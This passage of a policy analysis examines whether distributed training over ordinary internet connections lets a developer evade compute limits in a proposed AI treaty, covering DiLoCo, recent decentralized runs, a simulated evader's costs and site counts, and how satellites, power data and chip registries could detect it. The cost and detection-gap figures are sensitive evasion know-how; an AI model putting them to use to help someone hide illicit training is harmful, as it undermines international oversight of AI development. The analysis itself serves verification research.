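In DiLoCo, every site has to hold the whole model, and training takes much more memory than the parameters alone. AdamW keeps two extra numbers for each parameter. At 32 bits per number, the parameter and these two numbers take 12 bytes, or 1,200 GB for the 100-billion-parameter model. DiLoCo's outer optimizer needs another two numbers per parameter, which would bring the total to 2,000 GB. But in the streaming version, the chips only have to hold the outer optimizer's numbers for the fragment they are exchanging, about 20 GB, and the rest can stay in the server's ordinary memory.

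The example model would barely fit within the MIRI draft's memory limit of 1,280 GB for unregistered clusters, leaving little room for the intermediate results of the computation. DeepSeek-V3 would need about 8,000 GB at the same precision. Developers can reduce these amounts by storing some numbers with fewer bits, but memory still limits what a small site can train by itself.

Several small sites can get around this by dividing a model's layers among them. One site runs the first layers and passes its results, called activations, to the site with the next layers. During the correction phase, the sites pass gradients back in reverse order. Epoch AI describes several projects that have done this over slow connections, beginning with a 2023 method called SWARM.

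Unlike DiLoCo's traffic, this traffic depends on the amount of text the model processes, and the sites cannot save it up for 500 steps, because each one needs the previous one's output before it can start. Suppose the example model represents each token by 10,000 numbers of 16 bits, a plausible width for its size. A million tokens then produce 1.6 × 10¹¹ bits in each direction at every boundary between sites, which take 1,600 seconds to send at 100 Mbit/s. The computation would take only about 48 seconds at two sites with sixteen H100s each, running at 40% of their rated speed.

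This approach, too, depends on compression. Pluralis Research, a startup, designs its models to restrict the forms that activations between layers can take, which makes the activations up to a hundred times smaller. It has trained a model with eight billion parameters this way. In the example, hundredfold compression would cut the transfer time from 1,600 seconds to 16, short enough for the transfer to finish while the sites compute. Doubling the width of each layer doubles the activations but quadruples the computation, so larger models spend relatively less time communicating. Delay matters somewhat more than in DiLoCo, though sites can split a batch into pieces and work on one piece while waiting for another.

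The two methods can be used together. A group of sites can split one copy of a large model among themselves and exchange DiLoCo updates with other groups.

### Failures and mixed hardware

In the original DiLoCo, all sites wait for the slowest one before each round. That is tolerable with eight reliable data centers, but less so with hundreds of sites whose chips differ and whose connections fail. In Decoupled DiLoCo, each site instead trains at its own pace and sends fragments to a central program. Once a minimum number of sites have sent theirs, the program waits briefly for others if there is time to spare, then combines what has arrived, giving more weight to sites that have processed more text. A site that drops out can copy the current state from another and rejoin.

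The Decoupled DiLoCo Team tested the method by simulating failures among 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, so one fails every 26 seconds. Ordinary training, even in a version that can continue on fewer chips, did useful work only 58% of the time, compared with 88% for training split across eight independent sites. Models with five billion parameters trained under these simulated conditions had nearly identical average scores on text, at 69.7 for ordinary training and 69.8 for the decoupled version.

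The brief wait mattered in a test with two types of Google's own AI chips, where the slowest sites ran 18% behind the fastest and the team added further random variation. Waiting for every site left the chips idle 16% of the time. When the central program never waited, the chips stayed busy, but the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. With a short wait, the chips were just as busy and the score was 37.0.

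The team also trained a model with 12 billion parameters at eight sites across the United States. Training ran at about the same speed as with all the chips in one place, while data parallelism over the same links was more than ten times slower. The team calls the comparison with data parallelism somewhat contrived, because nobody would attempt data parallelism at that distance without reserving better connections.

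Google's links are also much faster than a home connection. The team simulated training a model with five billion parameters at eight data centers. With one-second steps, keeping the chips busy 95% of the time took 198 Gbit/s with data parallelism and 0.84 Gbit/s with 4-bit Decoupled DiLoCo. With five-second steps, Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.17 Gbit/s (170 Mbit/s). That is still more than 100 Mbit/s, so small sites on ordinary connections would need to exchange data less often or compress it more than Google did.

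One uncertainty in Ball's original argument was whether a run could mix different kinds of chips. Decoupled DiLoCo also shows that it can, at least when one company controls all the chips and writes the software. The method still depends on a central program, which is a weak point for anyone who wants a network that nobody can switch off.

### The cost of many copies

Engineering now seems able to solve most of the bandwidth problem, but the drop in model quality from averaging many copies may be harder to avoid. Charles and colleagues measured this drop by training models of different sizes with one, two, four and eight copies, keeping the total amount of text fixed for each size. The copies exchanged updates every 30 steps. The table shows how the final loss compared with data parallelism, where a positive number means a worse model.

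| Parameters | One copy | Two copies | Four copies | Eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.2% | not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

The penalty grows with the number of copies and mostly shrinks as models get larger. It did not shrink between 4 and 10 billion parameters, but the researchers predicted the best settings for those two sizes from smaller models instead of searching for them, which may have obscured the trend.

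One copy does better than data parallelism because the outer optimizer helps even when there are no other copies to average with. A developer with a single data center could use it too, so one copy is a stronger baseline. Eight copies of the 2.4-billion-parameter model are 1.5% worse than that baseline, compared with 1.1% worse than data parallelism.

One reason is that the copies learn different things. Rahman compares training to walking downhill. If two copies descend into neighboring valleys, their average may end up on the hill between them. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team found that updates from different sites are almost perpendicular to one another. The average of M perpendicular updates of equal length is shorter than each of them by a factor of √M, so with 16 sites the combined step is only a quarter as long. The team restores the length before applying the update. This considerably improved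 their 16-site models, which were still slightly worse than their eight-site models.

A difference of one or two percent sounds trivial, but loss falls very slowly as computation increases. Charles and colleagues fit their results with the formula

L ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^0.0116

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and M the number of copies. They increase the training text in proportion to the parameters, so computation grows with N². It follows that a run with M copies needs about M^0.24 times the computation of a run with one copy to reach the same loss. For eight copies that is a factor of 1.6. Epoch AI reads the study as showing a 1.5-fold loss at eight copies and extrapolates, "naively" in its own word, to a sixfold loss at 10,000. That amounts to losing another factor of 1.5 each time the number of copies grows eightfold. The fitted formula would give almost nine.

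Neither number is very reliable, because no test in the study went beyond eight copies and the formula assumes the same penalty for every size of model. The measurements imply a factor of about 2.2 at 35 million parameters and 1.3 at 2.4 billion. If that trend continues, sixfold is too pessimistic for a very large model. On the other hand, sites on slow connections would exchange much less often than every 30 steps, which increases the loss, although less so for large models. The 2023 experiments did go up to 64 workers, but going from 8 workers to 64 took eight times the computation and lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

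The penalty depends on the number of copies, not the number of chips, so a network of a few large sites loses much less than one of many small sites. If the sixfold figure is right, a network of 10,000 copies would need six times as many chips, or six times as long, to match a single data center. To match a data center's training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, the network would have to perform 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

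## How large are the models trained this way, and how large could they be?

Nobody has come near 10,000 copies. The largest recorded training run over the internet averaged about 17 copies at a time and used roughly half the computation at which the MIRI draft's ban would apply.

### The record

The table shows four public projects that pretrained language models over ordinary internet connections. The compute figures for Consilience 40B and Pluralis-8B come from the formula C ≈ 6ND.

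| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Computation (FLOP) | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 approved sites |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved sites |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | At least 70 sites, about 17 at a time |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards |

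The startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 with DiLoCo on sites of eight H100s each. Each site trained alone for 100 steps, which took about 38 minutes, and then spent 8.3 minutes exchanging updates with the others, so the chips were computing about 82% of the time. Epoch AI rates the model about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small, conventionally trained model from the same period that used a similar amount of computation. This suggests that training over the internet did little to reduce INTELLECT-1's performance.

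Consilience 40B, from the startup Nous Research, used almost five times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 but scored lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. A saved copy from its first run scored 24%, while INTELLECT-1 scored 33% and guessing gets 25%. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous Research called Consilience the largest distributed pretraining run ever and said it would now move "from provability to performance", starting with experiments to find a better mix of training data. A large amount of training computation shows that the network functioned, but the resulting model can still be nearly useless.

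Covenant-72B was both larger and far better. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that anyone with the right hardware could join. Contributors came through Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards them for useful work. In each round, a validating program checked on small samples of text whether contributors' updates reduced the prediction error, and accepted at most 20 updates. Sites computed for 20 minutes, then exchanged updates for 70 seconds over connections limited to 500 Mbit/s for downloads and 110 Mbit/s for uploads. The model was seven times the size of INTELLECT-1, and the chips were busy 94.5% of the time.

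The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had trained on nearly twice as much text. Llama 2 dates from 2023, though, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the two models differ in data and training recipe, so we can't tell from these scores how much quality the model lost by training at scattered sites. Jack Clark wrote in *ImportAI 449* (2026) that people would have been pleased to use the model in 2023 or 2024, but that it looked a bit old-fashioned by 2026.

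The whole network was small by industrial standards. Its batch sizes and timings imply about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, equivalent to 170 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed. Meta used nearly a hundred times as many H100s to train Llama 3.1-405B. A shortage of contributors limited the network more than bandwidth did, so the team had to lengthen the training schedule to get through the planned amount of text.

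Covenant-72B is also weaker evidence than it looks that decentralized training could evade the treaty draft's limits. Each site needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Going by Rahman's figures for that generation of hardware, eight B200s are about as fast as 18 H100s, which exceeds the draft's limit of sixteen, so every site would have had to register. INTELLECT-1's sites would not have had to, but that run was an eighth the size.

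Pluralis-8B was trained on much weaker hardware. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, divided the model into seven stages so that no contributor's machine had to hold more than one. The run continued for 40 days while machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. It achieved 63% as much training per unit of computing power as a conventional H100 cluster would, and its loss stayed close to that of a centralized reference run. In smaller tests with a billion parameters, training still worked when machines differed tenfold in speed. It deteriorated only when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in averaging, and it recovered once the failing machines were removed.

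Still, the network processed only about 170,000 tokens per second. For a model of this size, that is 8.8 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, or the output of 22 H100s at 40% of their rated speed. Hundreds of volunteers with gaming hardware therefore supplied a bit more computing power than one cluster at the treaty's sixteen-chip limit. At that pace, they would have needed three and a half years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A single program also decided which machines could join, so the network was still partly under central control.

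### Nothing larger since March 2026

A much larger run was supposed to follow Covenant-72B. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), an article by a company that sells blockchain infrastructure, the founder of Covenant AI quit Bittensor in April 2026, accusing one of Bittensor's co-founders of controlling the network. Community members restarted the training system from its public code, then announced a trillion-parameter run for the second half of May.

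No such model seems to have appeared. In August the same part of the network released a model with 8.6 billion parameters. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I* explains that contributors competed to improve the model instead of pooling their chips to train it. Each took the best model so far, trained it further however they liked, and submitted the result, which replaced the previous best if it predicted text better by a statistically clear margin. Over 70 days the organizers held 2,163 contests, and the challenger won 203.

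A relay like this needs little bandwidth, because contributors pass on finished models instead of exchanging updates. But it gives up most of the benefit of having many contributors. Nine out of ten challenges failed and added nothing to the final model. The successful ones had to come one after another, so the method shortens a long training run much less than DiLoCo does. Even so, the final model scored 75% on MMLU, eight points above Covenant-72B, with less than an eighth of the parameters. Better data and training recipes can evidently outweigh size, at least at this scale.

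Covenant-72B therefore still appears to hold the record for computation as of December 2026. A secret run would not be counted, but openly run projects have strong reasons to publicize their successes because they depend on attracting contributors and money.

### Could volunteer networks catch up?

Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest decentralized training runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs were growing about fivefold a year. The decentralized runs were then about a thousand times smaller than those used to train the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. If both trends continued, the decentralized runs would catch up in five and a half years, in the early 2030s.

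Epoch AI doubts this for reasons other than bandwidth. INTELLECT-1 used only two of the available techniques, local steps and 8-bit updates. Using 4-bit updates would halve the traffic, and sending only a quarter of the numbers would cut it by another factor of four, so the same connections could support a model eight times as large. That model would also need eight times as much text, so training it would take 64 times as much computation. Exchanging updates in the background could double the model's size again and quadruple the computation. Together, these steps would raise INTELLECT-1's 6 × 10²² FLOP to about 1.5 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI expects some of the techniques to fail at scale or in combination, but thinks there are enough of them.

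Epoch AI doubts that decentralized projects can gather enough chips, though plenty exist. It counted 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide, and the largest data centers each held about 300,000, less than 2% of the total. But most of the rest belong to companies that have their own uses for them, so Epoch AI looked at how much hardware earlier networks of independent owners had attracted.

Folding@home is the largest volunteer computing project so far. At its peak it performed 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Sustained for 100 days, that rate would total about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to the training of GPT-4. This assumes that the volunteers' machines would work as efficiently as a single cluster. With the sixfold efficiency loss that Epoch AI extrapolated for 10,000 copies, the run would be equivalent to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still more than the MIRI draft allows.

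Bitcoin gives a much higher figure, because its participants earn money. They have built about $30 billion of equipment, enough to pay for a one-gigawatt AI data center that could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This compares only spending, since Bitcoin's specialized machines cannot train a language model. A network that paid for training would have to persuade people to buy AI chips on the same scale, in competition with the largest technology companies.

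From these cases, Epoch AI concluded that decentralized runs could grow another 50- to 5,000-fold, enough for three to six more years at the current pace. The three-to-six-year estimate is hard to reconcile with growth of 20-fold a year, at which even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years. Epoch AI's main forecast was that decentralized runs would not reach the frontier this decade.

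The following year supports the forecast but not the trend behind it. Twentyfold growth from late 2025 would have meant a run of at least 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by December 2026. The largest known run is a tenth of that size, and Covenant AI was already training it when Epoch AI wrote. One year is a short time in a field with so few projects, and a single well-funded run could restore the trend. For now, recruitment looks like the harder problem, as Covenant-72B's missing contributors also suggest.

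How reassuring this gap is depends on where the limit is set. A network that trains with a thousandth of the computation used at the frontier poses little threat to a limit on only the largest models. But the MIRI draft sets its ban at only twice the computation used to train Covenant-72B, so doubling that computation would cross it, even with no further advance in methods. Epoch AI notes that decentralized projects limit how small a model regulators can hope to control by monitoring large data centers.

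### Companies that join their own data centers

The biggest developers also train models across several sites, in their case because they have trouble getting enough electricity in one place. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* reports that Google trained its first Gemini model in more than one data center, and that Microsoft had signed contracts worth over $10 billion to connect its data centers with optical fiber. Such companies don't have to rely on home broadband, so they can keep much closer to ordinary training methods.

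Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives the example of a network of 23 large sites, joined by 4,800 km of fiber and drawing ten gigawatts in total. As a stress test, Epoch AI considers pretraining a model that uses four trillion of its 72 trillion parameters for any given token, on 2,000 trillion tokens of text. By the usual formula, that would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred thousand times as much as Covenant-72B. Epoch AI judges the network technically feasible but expects that much of the capacity would go to uses that are easier to split up than pretraining.

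So the technical ceiling on distributed training is extremely high if a developer can build the links. Such a developer would be very hard to overlook, because the average site in the example would draw over 400 megawatts and laying the fiber is a large construction project. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own data centers able to supply enough computation for a frontier model, even if they spread it over several places. A rule based on each company's total chips would catch a joint run that a rule applied to each building separately might miss.

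Covenant-72B was trained across sites with uploads of 110 Mbit/s, so connecting many small sites no longer always requires large amounts of fiber. Transformer had argued that an evader would need that fiber, which was a reasonable inference from how the big companies work.

Low-communication methods have been tested less at company scale than one might infer from the published numbers. Google's experiments in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* simulated failures in a system of up to 2.4 million chips but ran on about a thousand real ones. Companies do have a reason to adopt the method even where bandwidth is plentiful, because it tolerates failures.

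### Rahman's simulated evader

The most important case for a treaty is a developer with plenty of money who deliberately keeps every site too small to register, since volunteers lack chips and the big companies can't hide theirs. No developer is known to have tried this, so Rahman built a simulator to estimate what one could achieve.

Rahman assumes that each of the evader's sites has at most the computing speed of sixteen H100s, the limit in the MIRI draft, and a consumer internet connection of 100 Mbit/s with a delay of a tenth of a second. The authorities are also assumed to use satellite images, power data, internet monitoring and inspections to look for illicit training. Rahman models only pretraining, arguing that post-training is easier to spread out.

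On the other hand, the evader has a lot of time. Developers normally avoid very long runs because a rival who starts later, with better chips and algorithms and a larger budget, will overtake them. An earlier model by Epoch AI puts the longest sensible run at

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and investment. At today's rates T is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a treaty would slow hardware progress to 6% a year, software to 50% and investment to 3%. T then comes to 740 days, so the simulated evader trains for up to two years.

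The simulator converts the operations that the chips perform, C, into the amount of conventional training that would have been as good:

E = η × C

Q = χ × E

Here η is the share of the computation left after the losses from working at separate sites. E can be compared with the computation used in a single data center to train a model of the same size. The factor χ accounts for a poor choice of model size, so Q is the computation a well-organized run would need to produce an equally good model.

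Rahman calculates η by multiplying several factors:

- Working alone between exchanges costs 2 to 10%. For a model with 250 billion parameters and 50 local steps, it is about 9%.
- Compressing updates 150-fold costs 1%, going by the results of Covenant-72B.
- Averaging many copies that have drifted apart costs anywhere from 10 to 85%. In most of the runs this is by far the largest loss.
- If one copy of the model is divided among several sites, compressing the traffic between its layers costs something as well. With eight sites per copy, only about 56% of the computation might remain.

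The other factor, χ, arises because small sites have little memory. For any amount of computation, there is a best ratio of training text to model size, which is about 25 tokens per parameter in the simulator. Adding sites gives an evader more computation, but each site can still hold only a model of limited size. The extra computation has to go into training on more text, which past that ratio improves the model less than making it larger would. Researchers call a model trained well past the best ratio overtrained.

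For example, 34 sites training for two years perform about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Losses from distribution leave 37% of that, or 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure Rahman compares with the legal thresholds. But the model is trained on seven times as much text as is ideal for its size, which reduces the quality-adjusted figure to 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

These are the cheapest ways the simulator found to reach each target:

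| Target, before the quality penalty | FLOP | Sites | Cost of hardware | FLOP after the quality penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft's ban | 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 7 | $6.3 million | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| EU threshold | 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 101 | $91 million | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
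| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 2,880 | $2.3 billion | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Californian threshold | 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are Epoch AI's estimates. The costs include chips, servers and networking equipment but not buildings, electricity or staff, which would matter a lot for someone running thousands of sites. Rahman worked from a version of the treaty draft that limited only computing speed, and some of the middle rows rely on sites with more than 1,280 GB of memory. Rahman recommends adding a memory limit of 1,280 GB, which would raise the cost of the 10²⁵ run by about half but leave it affordable for many companies and almost any government.

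Costs rise gently at first and then very steeply. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP multiplies the cost by 19, and going from there to 10²⁶ multiplies it by 124. This is partly because each copy of the model in the two largest runs is split across two sites, which must constantly exchange data. In the two-site run at the top of the table, each site performs about 8 × 10²³ operations in two years. At that rate, 4,706 sites could perform nearly 4 × 10²⁷, but the 10²⁶ run accounts for only about 2.5 × 10²⁶. The chips therefore seem to spend over 90% of their time waiting for the network.

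### How much depends on the internet connection

Rahman also varied the bandwidth for the 10²⁵ run.

| Bandwidth at each site | Sites | Cost of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Mbit/s | 3,082 | $2.8 billion |
| 30 Mbit/s | 168 | $119 million |
| 100 Mbit/s | 34 | $31 million |
| 300 Mbit/s | 23 | $19 million |
| 1 Gbit/s | 16 | $13 million |

Above 100 Mbit/s, a tenfold increase in speed cuts the cost by little more than half. Below 30 Mbit/s, the cost rises steeply. Average home upload speeds are above that level, at 57 Mbit/s in the United States and 47 Mbit/s in China, which gives costs of $31 million and $34 million. Anyone who puts hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of chips at a site can afford a better connection than the average household has.

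The models in the table differ in quality because the simulator minimizes the cost of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP before the quality penalty. The run at 10 Mbit/s trains a larger model, with a near-ideal balance of model size and training data, and is worth 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP after the penalty. The run at 1 Gbit/s trains a small, heavily overtrained model and is worth 5.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For models of equal quality, the difference in cost would be somewhat smaller than 2.8 billion to 13 million.

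### Does the result support the claim?

Rahman concludes that distributed training can exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold and produce models "as capable as current frontier models", using only hardware below every proposed monitoring threshold. The claim about thresholds is much better supported than the claim about capability.

Breaking the MIRI draft's ban hardly requires distributed training. Scher and colleagues themselves estimated that one cluster at the sixteen-chip limit would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. Under Rahman's less optimistic assumptions about the chips' speed, it would take two clusters, and the loss from averaging two copies is small whichever estimate one uses. This result would hold despite almost any error in the simulator. An evader who did not want to wait two years could finish in six months with eight or nine sites, for roughly $7 million.

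At the other end of the table, the quality penalty cancels most of the computation in the 10²⁶ FLOP run. The run is worth 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of well-organized training, about the same as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, released in 2025, is three times that. Spending $3.8 billion on hardware instead of $31 million, 124 times as much, would give an evader only 3.3 times the quality-adjusted computation, so few developers would choose the larger run if they had any alternative.

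Rahman replies that the penalty is too harsh because developers often overtrain on purpose. A small model takes less computation to run, and a popular model may use about as much computation for inference over its lifetime as for training, so extra training can be worthwhile. This is a fair point about a model trained on twice or even seven times the ideal amount of text, but it seems much less convincing for the 10²⁶ run, which goes 51 times beyond the balance point.

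A better argument for Rahman's side is that algorithms have improved since GPT-4, so the same amount of computation would now produce a more capable model. DeepSeek-V3 needed less than a sixth of GPT-4's computation, and seven small sites could match that computation for $6.3 million, with almost no loss of quality. But honest developers benefit from the same algorithms and have far more computation, so better algorithms help an evader produce a useful model but don't close the gap to the frontier.

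There is also less evidence for larger runs. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, and extrapolates to models up to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. The results for a few dozen sites look plausible. Averaging 34 copies should multiply the computation needed by about 2.3 according to the formula of Charles and colleagues, and the simulator's total efficiency loss is a factor of 2.7. This is not independent confirmation, since Rahman relied partly on the same experiments. There is nothing to compare the results for thousands of sites with.

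Rahman checked the simulator against Covenant-72B, a real training run that appeared after the simulator was first developed. The run confirmed that sites can keep their chips busy over ordinary connections and that compression of about 150-fold can work, compared with the 16-fold the simulator had assumed. It averaged only about 17 copies, too few to test the largest source of loss. The conversion from lost accuracy to lost computation has a similar weakness, because it relies on a formula fitted to runs of up to 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Rahman says the true losses in larger runs could be higher or lower.

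Rahman assumes the evader has unlimited good text, which is more demanding than it first appears. Rahman says the largest runs would need tens of trillions of tokens, but by the formula C ≈ 6ND, a model with 180 billion parameters needs about 93 trillion tokens to use 10²⁶ FLOP. It needs about 235 trillion if one includes the computation lost to distribution, since that computation also processes text. Llama 3.1-405B was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, and an evader with that many would have to go through them about fifteen times. Rahman expects repetition to reduce quality moderately, which may be optimistic for this many passes. The 10²⁴ run needs only about three trillion tokens, less than many developers already have.

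Assuming two years of training is also generous, since each month gives the authorities another chance to find a site. Rahman grants this but argues that six-month runs would still far exceed the thresholds. That is clearly right for the MIRI draft's ban and probably right for Europe's threshold. A six-month run of 10²⁶ FLOP, however, would need at least four times as many sites as the two-year run, which already uses about 75,000 H100-equivalents. That would be nearly 19,000 sites, even if the extra copies caused no further loss.

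Under a treaty, a secret model should also be judged against the largest new model that anyone could lawfully train, rather than against today's frontier. If everyone else kept to 10²⁴ FLOP, even the 34-site run would be equivalent to six times the compute of that model. For $31 million, an evader could therefore probably get well past the treaty's limit. But models far above the limit already exist, and the evader's model would be weaker than the best that leading companies had built before the treaty came into force, unless it used algorithms that those companies had lacked.

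## Would an undeclared network of small sites be found?

The 34 small sites that Rahman prices at $31 million would have to run for two years without anyone noticing. Inspectors could look for the buildings, the chips inside them, or someone who knows about the operation and is willing to talk.

### Looking for buildings

Large data centers are easiest to recognize by their cooling. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands outdoors. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find facilities down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw ten megawatts. That many chips fit in a building of 2,000 square meters but need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of them looks unusual.

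Smaller sites look much more ordinary. The last column of this table assumes H100s running at 40% of their rated speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Where else it is common | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large commercial buildings | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 29 days |
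| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings | 10 months |

Electricity records have the same weakness. A data center draws a steady load day and night, unlike most businesses. At ten megawatts, it shares that pattern with smelters, chemical plants, cryptocurrency mines and between 335 and 1,325 other data centers worldwide. Power use would give inspectors a list they could work through, though it would not identify the data center on its own. At 0.1 megawatts, the comparison group includes millions of American businesses. A site at the MIRI draft's limit of sixteen H100-equivalents would draw about 16 kilowatts, roughly as much as two home car chargers.

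The ten-megawatt figure rests on one open study of a program that classifies satellite images. The program recognized every data center above ten megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this doesn't establish how small a detectable site can be, and that intelligence agencies may do better. The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the facility. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. The need for power would not necessarily prevent a state from running a site that large. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of the reactors on some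 aircraft carriers.

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, studied the extreme case of a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Satellites would probably not see it once it was running. But building it would require pressure vessels from one of perhaps 20 to 30 shipyards and one of a similar number of ships that can lay the power cable, and other states can watch both. Ships would also have to keep returning for repairs, since large training runs need constant attention. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheater would more likely build on land. However, the best chance of detection they identify is during construction, and a network of sixteen-chip sites has hardly any construction to observe, because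 each site fits inside an existing building.

Satellites would miss Rahman's evader even if all its chips were in one building. The 34 sites have 544 H100-equivalents in total, which would draw about half a megawatt, a twentieth of what satellites can reliably detect. A building just below the detection limit could reach the MIRI draft's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days and 10²⁵ FLOP in a month. So satellites could help enforce a limit on very large training runs, but not one at 10²⁴ FLOP.

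Splitting up the hardware gives the evader legal cover. The draft lets anyone own sixteen chips, but a hidden building with 544 violates it simply by being unregistered. The network as a whole is still illegal, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), Rahman's blog post summarizing the research, points out that the owner of a single discovered site could deny doing anything prohibited.

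Small hidden sites might matter less if they could only handle small jobs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) predicts that violators of a treaty might do forbidden research on small secret clusters but would want to do the heavy training on large, monitored clusters, where inspectors could spot the new methods. Distributed training weakens this safeguard because it lets violators do more of the heavy training on the small clusters.

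### Following the chips

Chips are easier to track than buildings, at least from the factory onward. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants could make the most advanced chips, and Ansari judges that a registry tracking each chip from manufacture to destruction is feasible in the near term. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such tracking to remain effective as compute thresholds fall, because it follows chips individually. If it works, inspectors need to search for hidden hardware only once, when the treaty begins.

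A registry is also well suited to detecting distributed training, because the evader needs more chips than an honest developer would, and each extra chip is another chance for a discrepancy in the records. But this only works if the registry covers small owners. Baker and colleagues suggest that users of small quantities could be exempt from tracking. That would save a lot of paperwork, but it would also exempt every site in a distributed network, since each is a small user.

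Chips could also help to verify where they are. In one proposal, a trusted server sends a chip a random challenge, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server measures how long the answer takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes t seconds, the distance d to the chip is at most

d ≤ ct / 2

where c is the speed of light, 300,000 km per second. An answer after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km. Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which narrows it to 1,000 km. A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is but never closer, and measurements from several servers narrow the area further.

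This would show that a chip registered in one country had not moved to a distant one, but it would not give an address. Rahman still thinks that location checks on a high enough share of chips would "preclude distributed training", because authorities could trace the chips that answered and would notice if many stopped answering. The checks also depend on the key staying secret. Baker and colleagues consider the track record of chip security features mixed at best, since individual researchers with small budgets have in several cases broken those of leading companies.

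The bigger problem is the chips that companies have already sold. According to Rahman, current hardware lacks these mechanisms, and manufacturers can add them later only if the chip already has suitable firmware. Even after chips with the mechanisms arrive, the old ones will remain useful for years, and an evader could combine them with newer, registered chips in one training run.

Nobody outside the industry knows exactly where the existing chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from Epoch AI on 20.2 million AI chips, of which 15.7 million can be traced to an owner. About 1.1 million of the rest belong to unidentified Chinese owners, and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Epoch AI had traced only 15% of all the chips to specific buildings.

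Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* is based on company disclosures, sales figures and analysts' estimates. A government could demand the sellers' own records, so it might trace more chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could account for much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips untraced. However, Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its figures for China, and it doesn't track what owners do with their hardware.

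A million missing chips would probably have many different owners, but an evader needs only a small fraction of them. If all chips were equally fast, Rahman's 34-site run would need about one in 37,000 of the world's AI chips, and the 4,706-site run one in 270. A registry would have to account for 99.6% of all chips to rule out the larger run by chip count alone, which seems conceivable after a few years of effort. Ruling out the smaller run would require accounting for 99.997%.

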